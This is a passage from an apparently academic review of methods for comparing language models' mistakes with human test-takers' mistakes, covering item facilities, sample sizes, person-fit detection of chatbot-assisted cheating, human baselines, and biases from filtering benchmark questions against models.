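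This simulation is useful because the models scored close to the ceiling. All 12 configurations got 81% of the items right, which limits any correlation with the candidates' results. The predicted correlation of 0.63 already accounts for the models' large advantage, but the observed correlation was lower, at 0.40, so high scores alone do not explain why models and candidates find different items hard. The result depends on one run per configuration and on the simulation's assumption that the models have the same advantage across the test. That assumption would fail for a model that is better at pharmacology than at reading X-rays, or for one with abilities unlike any person's.

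Models' results do not seem to reduce to one ability, even when models are compared only with each other. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from six benchmarks, using three factors. School maths problems loaded most strongly on one factor and questions about everyday procedures on another. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, dominated the third factor, which the researchers named misconception resistance.

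A separate factor of this kind would mean that a model's skill at calculation is a poor guide to whether it avoids common misconceptions. But the researchers chose to use three factors, partly because three gave stable results when they split the data at random. Each factor also corresponds closely to one benchmark, so it may reflect the style or format of that benchmark's questions as much as an ability. Students who are good at calculation can have misconceptions too, but the study has no human answers, so we can't tell from it whether the two abilities are as separate in people.

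DIF can be a sign that a test measures several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for DIF between groups of models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that models ought to refuse. It sorted the models into three bands by ability and compared the groups within each band. It did this both with a single ability score and with separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright requests. An item that shows DIF under the single score but not under the separate scores would suggest that the single score combines different abilities.

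In the chemistry study, items 6 and 7 might no longer stand out if Zeinfeld and colleagues matched students and chatbots separately on their skill with drawings and with text. Drawings would still be harder for the chatbots, but the difference would apply to that type of question rather than to two odd items. The test's 22 items include too few of each type for reliable separate scores. The researchers mention that the results might change in this way, and add that pooling several chatbots could have a similar effect.

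### Recognising AI answers by their pattern

If models and students find different questions hard, a model's pattern of right and wrong answers should differ from that of students with the same score. Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used this idea to look for signs of AI cheating in multiple-choice tests, where the answers contain no text for detection software to examine. They applied person-fit statistics, which measure how far a respondent's pattern departs from the expected one.

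The simplest of these, G, counts the pairs of items in which a respondent misses the easier one and gets the harder one right. On a five-item test numbered from easiest to hardest, a student who gets only items 1, 2 and 3 right fits the ranking perfectly and has a G of 0. One who gets 1, 2 and 4 right has a G of 1, and one who gets 3, 4 and 5 right has a G of 6, the highest possible for three correct answers. Dividing G by that maximum gives G*, which runs from 0 to 1. The other two, U3 and ZU3, also take account of how far apart the items are in difficulty.

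In the chemistry test, missing item 7 but getting item 19 right adds one to a respondent's G, because 97% of the students got item 7 right and only 37% got item 19 right. Chatbots produce many such pairs. Strugatski and Alexandron ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on this test and on a 20-item section of the entrance exam, then added the runs to the students' results so that the runs made up 5% of the respondents. In all 24 combinations of chatbot, test and statistic, the chatbots' values were significantly higher than the students' (p < 0.00001).

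The three chatbots also differed from one another. In chemistry, GPT-4o's G values differed significantly from those of the other two, and on the entrance exam the chatbots differed on three of the four statistics. So there is no single AI pattern to look for, and pooling chatbots for a DIF analysis can hide items that are hard for only one of them.

A method can find a significant difference between groups and still be unreliable for judging an individual. If a cut-off caught 90% of copied answer sheets and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, and 50 of 1,000 candidates had copied, it would flag 45 cheats and about 48 honest students. The method also weakens as cheating spreads, because the items' difficulty ranking comes from the same pool of answers, and copied sheets make up more of that pool. Strugatski and Alexandron varied the share of AI answers from 5% to 25% and found that the results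 were sensitive to it.

Detection becomes even harder as models improve. A perfect answer sheet has a G of 0 and looks like the work of an ideal student, so the statistics are useful only if the chatbot makes mistakes. All three chatbots in the study date from 2024. A student who copies only the answers to the hardest questions could also get a low G.

Honest students can also show unusual patterns of answers. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) criticise the habit of treating unusual responses as a fault in the test-taker. Following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, they argue that such responses can come from an unintended interaction between a person and the way a test is designed or administered. A student who is strong in chemistry but new to the language of the exam may miss easy items with subtle wording and get hard items with formulas right. That student's answers to items 14 and 15 could look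 very much like a chatbot's.

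## Who the human respondents are and how many there are

Each of these comparisons sets a model against a particular group of students. Another group taking the same test would have produced different item facilities and a different level of agreement with the model. The size of the difference depends on how many students there are, who they are and how hard they try.

### What ten students can show about an item

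Suppose 6 of 10 students answer an item correctly. The item's facility, the proportion who answer correctly, is 0.60 for those ten, but the 95% confidence interval for all similar students runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. The item could be one that most students miss or one that about four in five get right.

This noise limits how well even a perfect model can correlate with the students. Suppose that in the whole student population, facilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2 across items, and that a model's chance of success on each item equals the population's facility exactly. Real differences between items then contribute a variance of 0.2² = 0.04 to the observed facilities. The luck of who happens to be in a sample of n students adds 0.20/n on average, because the average of p(1 − p) is 0.6 − 0.6² − 0.04 = 0.20. The highest correlation this model can expect is therefore

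cap = √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20/n))

The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that the most popular wrong answer in the population is also the most popular in the sample, with ties broken at random. It assumes an item whose three wrong answers draw 30%, 20% and 15% of the population.

| Students | 95% interval if 60% are right | Cap on the correlation | Chance that the true favourite distractor comes first |
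|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.82 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.95 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.98 | 92% |

Statisticians call the fraction under the root sign the reliability. It equals the expected correlation between the facilities from two separate groups of n students, which is only 0.67 for groups of ten. Researchers can therefore estimate the cap by taking the square root of the correlation between two groups' facilities. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) uses this relation to check an estimate of the cap for ratings of speech quality. Its method allows for some items being noisier than others. Noise also varies between exam questions, since a facility near 0.5 is less certain than one near 0.9.

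The number of students needed depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If the standard deviation of the facilities were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the cap with ten students would fall from 0.82 to 0.55. For the ratings in *SCRIBE* (2026), which covered 323 items, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when the items appeared without context and 25 to 29 when they appeared in context. Reaching the same reliability in the exam example would take 45 students.

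Noise in the model's results lowers the cap further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) combines the reliability of the human ratings with that of the model's predictions. In the exam example, a model with 30 runs per item and the same spread of results has a reliability of 0.86, so the cap with ten students is √(0.67 × 0.86), or about 0.76.

A model can also fall far short of the cap and still resemble a student. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes an ideal predictor from a typical person, whose answers the researchers correlate with the average of everyone else's. If the ten students are equally able, one student's answers correlate at only about 0.33 with the facilities from the other nine. A model that answers each item once and reaches 0.33 agrees with those nine as well as the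 tenth student does.

Studying wrong answers requires more people because only the students who miss an item provide information about its distractors. A sample of fifty students, the minimum that Liu and colleagues set for their items, would correctly identify the most popular distractor in the table's example about four times in five. Far fewer students are needed when a misconception is strong. On the ball item, 45%, 9% and 6% of students chose the three distractors, and even a sample of ten would put "zero" first about 94% of the time.

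Statistical models of items need even larger groups. *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* gives a rule of thumb of 250 to 500 respondents for a two-parameter item response model, and at least five times as many respondents as there are response options on the whole test. A test of 21 items with four options each has 84 options, so it would need at least 420 students. *Item difficulty index, discrimination index, and reliability*, which analyzes South Korea's health licensing exams, calculates item discrimination only for tests with more than 100 examinees.

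### More people or more items

More students make each item's facility more accurate, but a precise estimate of a model's correlation with those facilities also requires many items. If the correlation is 0.50 on a 21-item test like the Trento inventory, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.77, even with a million students. With 500 items, it would run from 0.43 to 0.56. A study with 1,000 items and only ten students would give a precise figure that is too low, about 0.41 for a true correlation of 0.50.

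For *GAIN* (2026), seven crowd workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, which gave 8,400 decisions in total. They chose whether to follow a rule, depart from it or refer the decision to someone else. With only seven answers per item, the correlation on an exam with the facilities above could not exceed 0.76.

Klein and colleagues studied how the number of items affects the uncertainty in kappa, which measures how far two respondents miss the same items beyond chance. From a test of N items, they draw N at random with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. They recompute kappa, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. At 400 items the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole gap between people and models in the 2021 vision study by Geirhos and colleagues.

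They then ranked that study's 52 models by their agreement with people and checked how much the redrawing changed the ranking. The average Kendall's tau between the original and redrawn rankings was 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how closely they resemble the brain, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second.

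The method works poorly for strong models on short tests. If a model misses one of 21 items, about 36% of the redrawn tests don't include that item. On those tests the model has a perfect score and a kappa of zero, which pulls the estimate down. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of people, because the procedure redraws only the pictures. Typically only four to six people judged each set of pictures in the 2021 study, and a different group might have agreed more or less with the models.

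A test can also contain less information than its number of items suggests. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 questions about industrial equipment from 118 rules that engineers had written. Models' results on questions from the same rule were so alike that the researchers put the effective number at about 130. Students from the same class can have a similar effect, because they share a teacher. If 270 students come from ten classes of 27 and the correlation between classmates' results is 0.1, they carry as much information as

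270 / (1 + 26 × 0.1) = 75

unrelated students.

### What published human baselines leave out

The fullest review of human baselines is *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025). They derived a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation, then applied it to 115 human baselines in studies of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, including language models. They concluded that existing methods are too loose and too poorly documented to measure reliably how people and models differ, even though many papers claim "super-human" performance.

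Romero, Martínez-Plumed, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, name the main faults that reviews of comparisons between people and models have found: samples that are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

The checklist covers how to design, run and report a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on it for a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and most of the standard's requirements apply equally to school exams. A report should give the number of people, their qualifications, and how the researchers recruited them and elicited their best performance. It should also give the human score with its uncertainty, and disclose any difference between the human test and the model's.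 Researchers who use no human baseline should explain why.

They also repeat Wei's advice to calculate the sample size in advance. Estimating a facility near 0.6 to within 0.10 takes about 92 students, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 370. Their invented example of good reporting gives an average score of 62% for 15 experts, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The interval lets readers see how imprecise an estimate from such a small sample is.

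The studies described earlier vary in how well they meet this checklist. The Trento team reported who its 267 students were, but the skill of the players in the Japanese quiz app is unknown.

### Nine practitioners and 40 maintenance questions

As a human baseline for their maintenance questions, De Silva and colleagues also recruited nine engineering practitioners from their research network, most of whom monitored or operated equipment. Each answered the same 40 four-option questions in one session without outside help. The practitioners averaged 45.0%, and their scores ranged from 25.0% to 67.5%. The 29 models averaged 56.0% on the same questions, and seven of them beat the best practitioner.

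The researchers call the panel small, especially for types of equipment that had only one question, and note that none of the nine had the specialist certificates held by the people who wrote the rules. They therefore claim only that the best models outperform the working practitioners on their panel, not that models match certified specialists.

That narrower claim is reasonable, but it does not extend far beyond the nine people. If they were a random sample of practitioners, the 95% interval around their average would run from about 35% to 55%. The study tests each model against 45.0% as if that were the exact human average, and finds six models significantly better. Fewer models might be significantly better if the test allowed for uncertainty in the human average.

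The panel is too small to support the researchers' central conclusion that experience with the equipment does not help. The four people who reported direct experience with the two main types of equipment averaged 41.9%, and the other five averaged 47.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 27 points worse to about 15 points better for the experienced group.

On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the correct answer. The true proportion of practitioners who would answer such a question correctly could still be as high as 0.30. But blind guessing would leave only about three of the 40 questions without a correct answer, so a tempting wrong option or a disputed answer key probably explains some of the 12. The study does not report which wrong options the practitioners chose, and nine people would be too few to always identify the most popular one.

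The best model answered 10 of these 12 questions correctly, which the researchers present as evidence that models have some specialist knowledge. The comparison favours the model because the researchers selected questions that every human had answered wrong. A tenth practitioner would probably also have got some of them right. A fairer check would also count how many people got the model's missed questions right.

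### Which people count as human

Students' answers depend on whether they have been taught the topic. Suppose that before a course, students answer the ball item as in the first section, with 45% choosing "zero" and 9% choosing "it depends on the ball's mass". After the course, 70% answer correctly, 10% choose "zero", 12% choose the mass option and 8% choose the upward one. A model that chooses the mass option when it errs would match the class's most common mistake only after the course, even though the model had not changed. Researchers who compare a model with students therefore need to state when the students took the test.

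*AwarenessBench* (2026) recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, paid each $70 and allowed up to five hours. Separate groups can show whether a model's results are closer to those of one kind of person than another, although 12 people per group give only a rough estimate of the share who answer each question correctly. For *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), four novices and four experts, all unpaid volunteers, answered five baseline questions each. The resulting 20 answers per group are too few to compare which questions each group found hard.

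Expert baselines measure what a well-prepared person can do. *SciPredict* (2026) asked specialists, 74.4% of whom had doctorates, to predict the results of experiments in their own fields. Otherwise, a biologist's mistakes on physics questions would have counted as expert mistakes.

The human score also depends on how researchers combine several people's attempts. For *TasteVal* (2026), 24 specialists designed and interpreted AI experiments, with at least two people per task, and the best attempt became the human score. If 60% of students answer an exam item correctly, at least one of two randomly chosen students will do so 84% of the time. The best attempt is a sensible measure of what experts can achieve, but using it removes many of the mistakes that a study of error profiles needs.

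Online samples have a similar problem. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compares models with 480 native speakers recruited online, 40 for each of 12 languages. The researchers replaced 39 participants who left answers incomplete, failed attention checks, or answered in under a second or over a minute. Such screening keeps out people who are not really doing the task, but inattentive and hurried students also sit exams, and their answers count toward the facilities that publishers report.

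### How hard the respondents try

The American school tests that Säuberli and colleagues used come from a programme whose results have no consequences for the students. *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests* notes that the international PISA and TIMSS studies also have no effect on participants' grades, though their scores can affect national policy. Students who do not try can appear to know less than they do, as *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* explains. Participants in laboratory experiments often have little reason to try hard either, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*.

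When students guess instead of trying, the effect on a comparison with a model depends on where in the test they do it. Suppose 20% of students guess blindly on every four-option item. A facility of 0.90 falls to 0.77, and one of 0.30 falls to 0.29. The class average drops, but the items keep their order, and the expected correlation with a model barely changes. If students instead start guessing near the end of the test, the late items look harder than they are, and a model that answers each item separately would seem to do unusually well on them.

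Researchers can use response times to look for blind guesses. *Myths and realities* describes studies that drop answers given too quickly for the student to have read the question, a practice called motivation filtering. Researchers cannot do this with facilities published without response times.

Low stakes do not always reduce scores, however, so an ungraded test does not necessarily underestimate its students. Segarra, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Student performance on the Test of Scientific Literacy Skills*, found that grading a science test in a university biology course did not change students' performance. But the grade also carried low stakes, so the result does not show how the same students would do on an entrance exam.

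### Representative adults and whole populations

Some researchers want to replace convenience samples with a standard human reference group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to track progress towards AI that has the full range of human cognitive abilities. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The system's result would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

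This would make claims about "human-level" AI much easier to interpret, and it addresses several of the faults Wei lists. But a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, so placing a system at the 99th percentile would require many more people. Burnell's team accepts that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to cover the full scope of human ability.

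Adults are mostly the wrong population, though, for comparing models' mistakes with students' mistakes. A 45-year-old who last studied physics at school may miss the ball item because of a lifelong misconception or because they have forgotten the material. Someone designing a tutor for first-year students needs to know which mistakes those students make.

Romero and colleagues go further and propose scales anchored to the whole world population. They start from tests with published success rates, including PISA, TIMSS and ICAR, an open collection of reasoning tests. A language model rates how much each item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models also estimate what share of the world's people would answer the item correctly, given the success rate in the original sample and a description of who was in it. If that share is p, the item's difficulty level is

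L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. An AI system's level would then have the same meaning on any test.

To check the estimates, the researchers gave the models the success rates of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the rates for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted rates did (about 0.83).

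The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the group the model has to predict, and both took the same test. No one has given the items to a sample of the whole world. The researchers acknowledge that the models have Western biases and that the TIMSS errors grew with cultural distance. They regard the weak TIMSS results as a problem that better models and calibration could solve.

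The method also excludes items that need pictures, where some of the largest differences between models and students occur. If language models estimate the human success rates, a study that finds that models and people struggle with the same items may partly be comparing models with models. Using observed results from a known group of students avoids this problem.

### The case for small groups of experts

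Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that larger samples do not fix weak measurement or weak theories, and that psychology has a long record of robust results from experiments on a few people. In these experiments, each person gives many responses, and the researcher checks whether the effect appears in each person separately. In a passage quoted in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, Smith and Little call estimates for a whole population "arguably of secondary concern".

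A few respondents who each answer many questions can be enough for studying individuals. Suppose ten people each classify 1,280 pictures, as in the 2020 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, and each of them agrees more with the other people than with a model. If the ten are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 74% of the population. Adding pictures would then help more than adding people in measuring how large the difference in agreement is for each person.

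Smith and Little's argument for testing a few people many times does not carry over to item facilities. An item's facility is the proportion of a population that answers it correctly, and Smith and Little treat population estimates as secondary. A student also cannot answer the same exam item 100 times, because by the second attempt the student would remember it. Ten students who each answer 1,000 different items still provide only ten answers to each item.

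The nine members of the maintenance panel answered 40 questions each, and their scores differed by up to 42.5 points, so no single member could represent the others.

Small expert groups are better suited to checking whether an item has a defensible answer. If ten out of ten specialists independently choose the keyed answer, at least 72% of similar specialists probably would too, and a model that disagrees has probably made a mistake. If they split between two options, the item needs revision before anyone counts the model's answer as wrong. Finding out which of the remaining distractors students tend to choose still requires testing a class.

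## How the choice of questions tilts the comparison

The questions in a test are a sample too, and how a researcher picks them can create or hide a difference between students and a model. Suppose a student and a model each answer 1,000 questions, each gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the researcher then keeps only the 200 questions that the model missed, the student scores 80% on these and the model 0%, although they did equally well on the full set.

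If the model answers the 200 items again, its new score depends on why it missed them. If it has an 80% chance on every item and missed these by bad luck, it scores about 80%. If it lacks the knowledge that these items require, it scores 0% again. If it always misses 100 of the 1,000 items and has an 8 in 9 chance on each of the rest, it averages 80% overall and gets about 44% of the 200 right on its second attempt. Statisticians call this recovery regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time, because the luck in the first result does not repeat.

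Keeping only the 200 items that the student missed reverses the result, so the student scores 0% and the model 80%. Checking the student's score requires another student, because the first would remember the items. An equally able student whose mistakes are unrelated to the first student's would score 80%, while one with the same misconceptions would miss many of the same items. The 12 maintenance questions that none of the nine practitioners solved are items of this kind.

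Leaving out easy items also distorts measures of agreement. Researchers may drop items that the model and the student both get right, since these contain no mistakes to compare. In the example, this removes 640 items and leaves 40 that both missed, 160 that only the model missed and 160 that only the student missed. Error consistency falls from 0 on the full set to −0.80, which makes two unrelated sets of mistakes look like near opposites.

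Choosing respondents by their results has a similar effect. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of model rankings, points out that sorting models by score selects for luck as well as ability. If ten models would all score 80% in the long run and each takes a 100-question test once, the top score will be about 86% on average. A researcher who compares students with the top-scoring model would then overestimate its ability by about six points.

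### Keeping the questions that a model failed

Builders of AI benchmarks often discard questions that models answer correctly, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects scores. They used four sets of language questions and 18 models that have long been superseded. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

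Every model did worse on questions filtered against a strong model. In one set, the task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after the harshest filter, when guessing would give about 33%. The choice of filter also changed the ranking: nearly every model lost several places when the filter was built from the same pretrained model, and none gained. The questions left by such a filter were particularly hard for that pretrained model, and not just for one training run, since the copies used for filtering and scoring had been trained separately.

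TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular falsehoods, allows a similar check because Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) filtered only about half of it. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them several times on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Human judges rated the truth of each answer from 0 to 1. The paper gives the average ratings for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered 380, so the average for the filtered 437 can be calculated.

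| Model | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (the filter) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

GPT-3 and GPT-J score the same on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-3 scores about ten points lower on the filtered ones. A comparison on the whole benchmark would therefore exaggerate how untruthful GPT-3 was relative to GPT-J or a person. Even the unfiltered half is biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues wrote it after seeing which questions the model had got wrong. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) later found in *Benchmark Inflation* that other models of the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered half. They used only that half in their own study, partly because the model used for filtering was no longer available.

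Many newer benchmarks use a panel of models to filter questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used multiple-choice test for models, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when one more correct answer would remove the question, and the question then stays only if the member gets it wrong.

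To measure the penalty, Li swapped panel members for outside models and compared the scores. With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 points on a set of programming tasks and 6.48 points on the original MMLU questions. The loss shrank to 0.39 points with 96 members and 1.03 with 64. Li also scored the members on the same programming tasks in a second prompt format, using answers that had not counted as votes, and about a third of the penalty remained. This suggests that most of the penalty came from the particular answers that had counted as votes, though the change of format may also have affected the scores.

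No people took part in Li's study. But if students take a test that a panel of models filtered this way, a model from that panel has a disadvantage of a few points that is unrelated to what it knows.

### A 2026 benchmark that also tested people

*Humanity's First Exam* presents questions meant to be simple for people and embarrassing for a model to miss. New questions were written in May and June 2026, and each was kept only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four runs. The selected questions were also given to people.

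That filter is loose. If each of the five models has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the question still has a 64% chance of passing, because one wrong answer in 20 attempts is enough. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly. Better models and regression to the mean could both have contributed to those scores.

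The study also shows how often failures repeat. On its strictest measure, a model must answer four versions of a question correctly in four runs each. About half of the shortfall on this measure came from questions a model failed in all six of its runs, and the rest from questions it failed in only some. Real failures thus resemble the mixed case in the example above.

The researchers then filtered the questions by how people did. Four people answered each of the 315 original questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and later dropped others with flaws. On the 136 that remained, the same people's answers were 90.8% correct. Part of that rise is luck, because the researchers used the same answers to select the questions and to calculate the score. All four people had solved 50.5% of the 315 questions,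 and exactly three had solved 29.2%. If the share of people who can solve each question follows a beta distribution that reproduces these figures, four new people would score about 85% on the remaining questions.

People and models did worst on different kinds of question. People were least accurate on maths (76%) and verbal reasoning (77%) and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%). The models' accuracy ranged from 98% on maths to 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between people's and models' accuracy was −0.64.

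The selection rule may have produced some of this reversal. If a model solves nearly all logic puzzles, a question writer has to make a puzzle tricky to fool it, and tricky puzzles fool people too. A picture question doesn't need to be tricky if models often miscount objects. People would then look weak in the categories where models are strong, even if they found ordinary logic puzzles no harder than ordinary counting. Models' weakness with pictures is probably real, since other studies found it on exams that weren't filtered against models. Measuring whether people find logic harder than counting would require an unfiltered set of questions.

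Filtering questions by people's answers also hides any remaining agreement between models and people on which questions are hard. Models did slightly worse on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that three had solved (93%). But the filter had already removed the questions that people found very hard, so this comparison covers only a narrow range of difficulty.

### Keeping the questions that separate strong students from weak ones

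Exam designers prefer items with high discrimination, and *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) recommends the same for tests that people and models share. It argues that defining a good question as one a human can answer and a computer cannot is too crude, because people differ from one another and so do models.

The principle makes a test more informative about students, but it removes many items that a model might fail and students wouldn't. An item that 97% of students get right can do little to distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, so a designer has reason to drop it. But a model may get such an item wrong if it depends on reading a simple drawing. In the chatbot comparison, for example, the usual minimum for discrimination excludes chemistry item 5, on which the students did better than the chatbots.

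Selection by discrimination also tends to leave items of medium difficulty, which weakens any correlation between the items' facilities and a model's results. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 across a full pool of items. If the selected items have facilities only half as spread out, and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to

0.5 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) = 0.28

The model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

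Discrimination estimates regress to the mean too. Suppose 200 trial items all have a true discrimination of 0.25, and designers keep the 50 with the highest estimates in a trial with 100 students. Their estimates will average about 0.37 in the trial but about 0.25 with the next class.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes fitting item response theory to people's and models' answers together, and looks for unambiguous questions on which models do worse than people. This at least judges the questions by both groups' answers, but it assumes that people and models share one ability scale, which the results from the Spanish health exams call into question.

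### Writing wrong options around students' mistakes

A student with a common misconception nearly always finds the matching option on a concept inventory. A model that misreads a drawing may reach an answer that no student would give, which won't be among the options.

Suppose the ball item comes with a drawing, and in 30 of 100 runs a model misreads it and concludes that the acceleration points sideways, which is not one of the four options. If the model then picks at random, about seven or eight of those runs will end on the correct answer and about as many on "zero". The correct guesses inflate the model's score, and the "zero" guesses make it look as if the model sometimes shares the students' misconception. GPT-5.2 did something similar when it chose the parabola on the Trento pendulum item.

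The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues collected many of its false options by searching the web for common misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. They acknowledge that their list cannot cover every false answer a model might give, particularly the irrelevant ones that small models tend to produce.

People may not believe the popular falsehood that a test question is written around. The human baseline for TruthfulQA was one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and gave true answers to 94% of them. The best model in the original study scored 58%. A survey of people without internet access would probably have found more belief in the falsehoods.

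Asking people and models the question without options first would show how many of each group's mistakes are missing from the wrong options. Test designers could then write options based on both groups' wrong answers.

### Items that experts find telling

Some test sets consist of questions that their authors consider revealing. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 trick questions designed to be trivially easy for people, but it did not test people on them. All eight models missed three of the questions in every run and answered ten correctly in every run. Without human results, it's unknown whether people would also miss those three.

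The choice of questions can also reflect which mistakes have already attracted attention. The categories in *Humanity's First Exam* came from elementary mistakes by models that people had shared widely on social media. People rarely share a model's correct answers to easy questions, so a collection that starts this way shows that certain failures exist, but not how common they are.

Experts may also rely on one famous test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of studies on whether models understand what other people think. Many of these studies use only the false-belief task, in which a child predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. A review of the psychological literature had counted 220 tasks and measures for the ability to understand what others think.

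Still, there are good reasons to let experts choose the questions. A typical exam question needs several skills at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a trial with 500 prompts in which broad categories often mixed several skills in a single prompt, and its later questions each target one skill. An expert can also write pairs of questions that differ in only one respect, which a random draw from past exams would seldom contain. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. When asked where fortune cookies originated, GPT-3 gave the popular but false answer, China, but it correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. The form of the question therefore probably didn't cause the mistake.

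One question per skill is not enough, though. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 runs. The other three versions together had 11 failed runs. An expert who had written only one of the four versions would have concluded that models have the skill or that they lack it, depending on the version.

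### When the answer key is in dispute

Filtering by failure also selects questions with bad answer keys, and students who know the material lose marks on these too. As the example with Liu's items showed, such questions can make up a large share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the older benchmarks it examined, where models' scores were already close to the maximum, mislabelled or badly written questions accounted for the majority of the models' errors. The share ranged from zero on some benchmarks to 93% on one, so it has to be checked for each test. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their filtered sets. Five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they agreed on the questions that remained.

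*Humanity's First Exam* audited the 251 question families whose original version people could solve, and dropped 115 of them for reasons that included ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, grading problems and versions that had changed the task. The questions had been selected partly because models failed them, and even after human solvers had checked them, almost half had a fault that the researchers considered serious.

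For other items, checking can't settle the key. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer 30 random items from each of nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. Participants rated each option on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers agreed with the official keys 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 for supportiveness, so a model that answered like most people would be marked wrong.

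This result doesn't apply directly to school exams. The team deliberately chose subjective tasks, and says that tasks with an objective standard, such as mathematics, raise different issues. The nine benchmarks are closer to essay marking or literary interpretation than to physics. On TruthfulQA, which is mostly factual, Lin and colleagues estimate that informed readers would dispute 2% to 6% of their judgements.

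Ying and colleagues recommend keeping questions on which people disagree and comparing the model with the whole spread of human answers. They separate these from badly worded questions, where answers differ only because people read the task differently. This approach makes sense for interpretation questions, but for an exam question with one correct answer, it is better to have specialists answer it without seeing the key or anyone's results.

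Specialists should check the answer key for all the items or for a random sample of them. Checking only the items that the model missed can raise its score but never lower it, because it leaves out items where the model's wrong answer matches a wrong answer in the key.

### Fixing the pool before anyone answers

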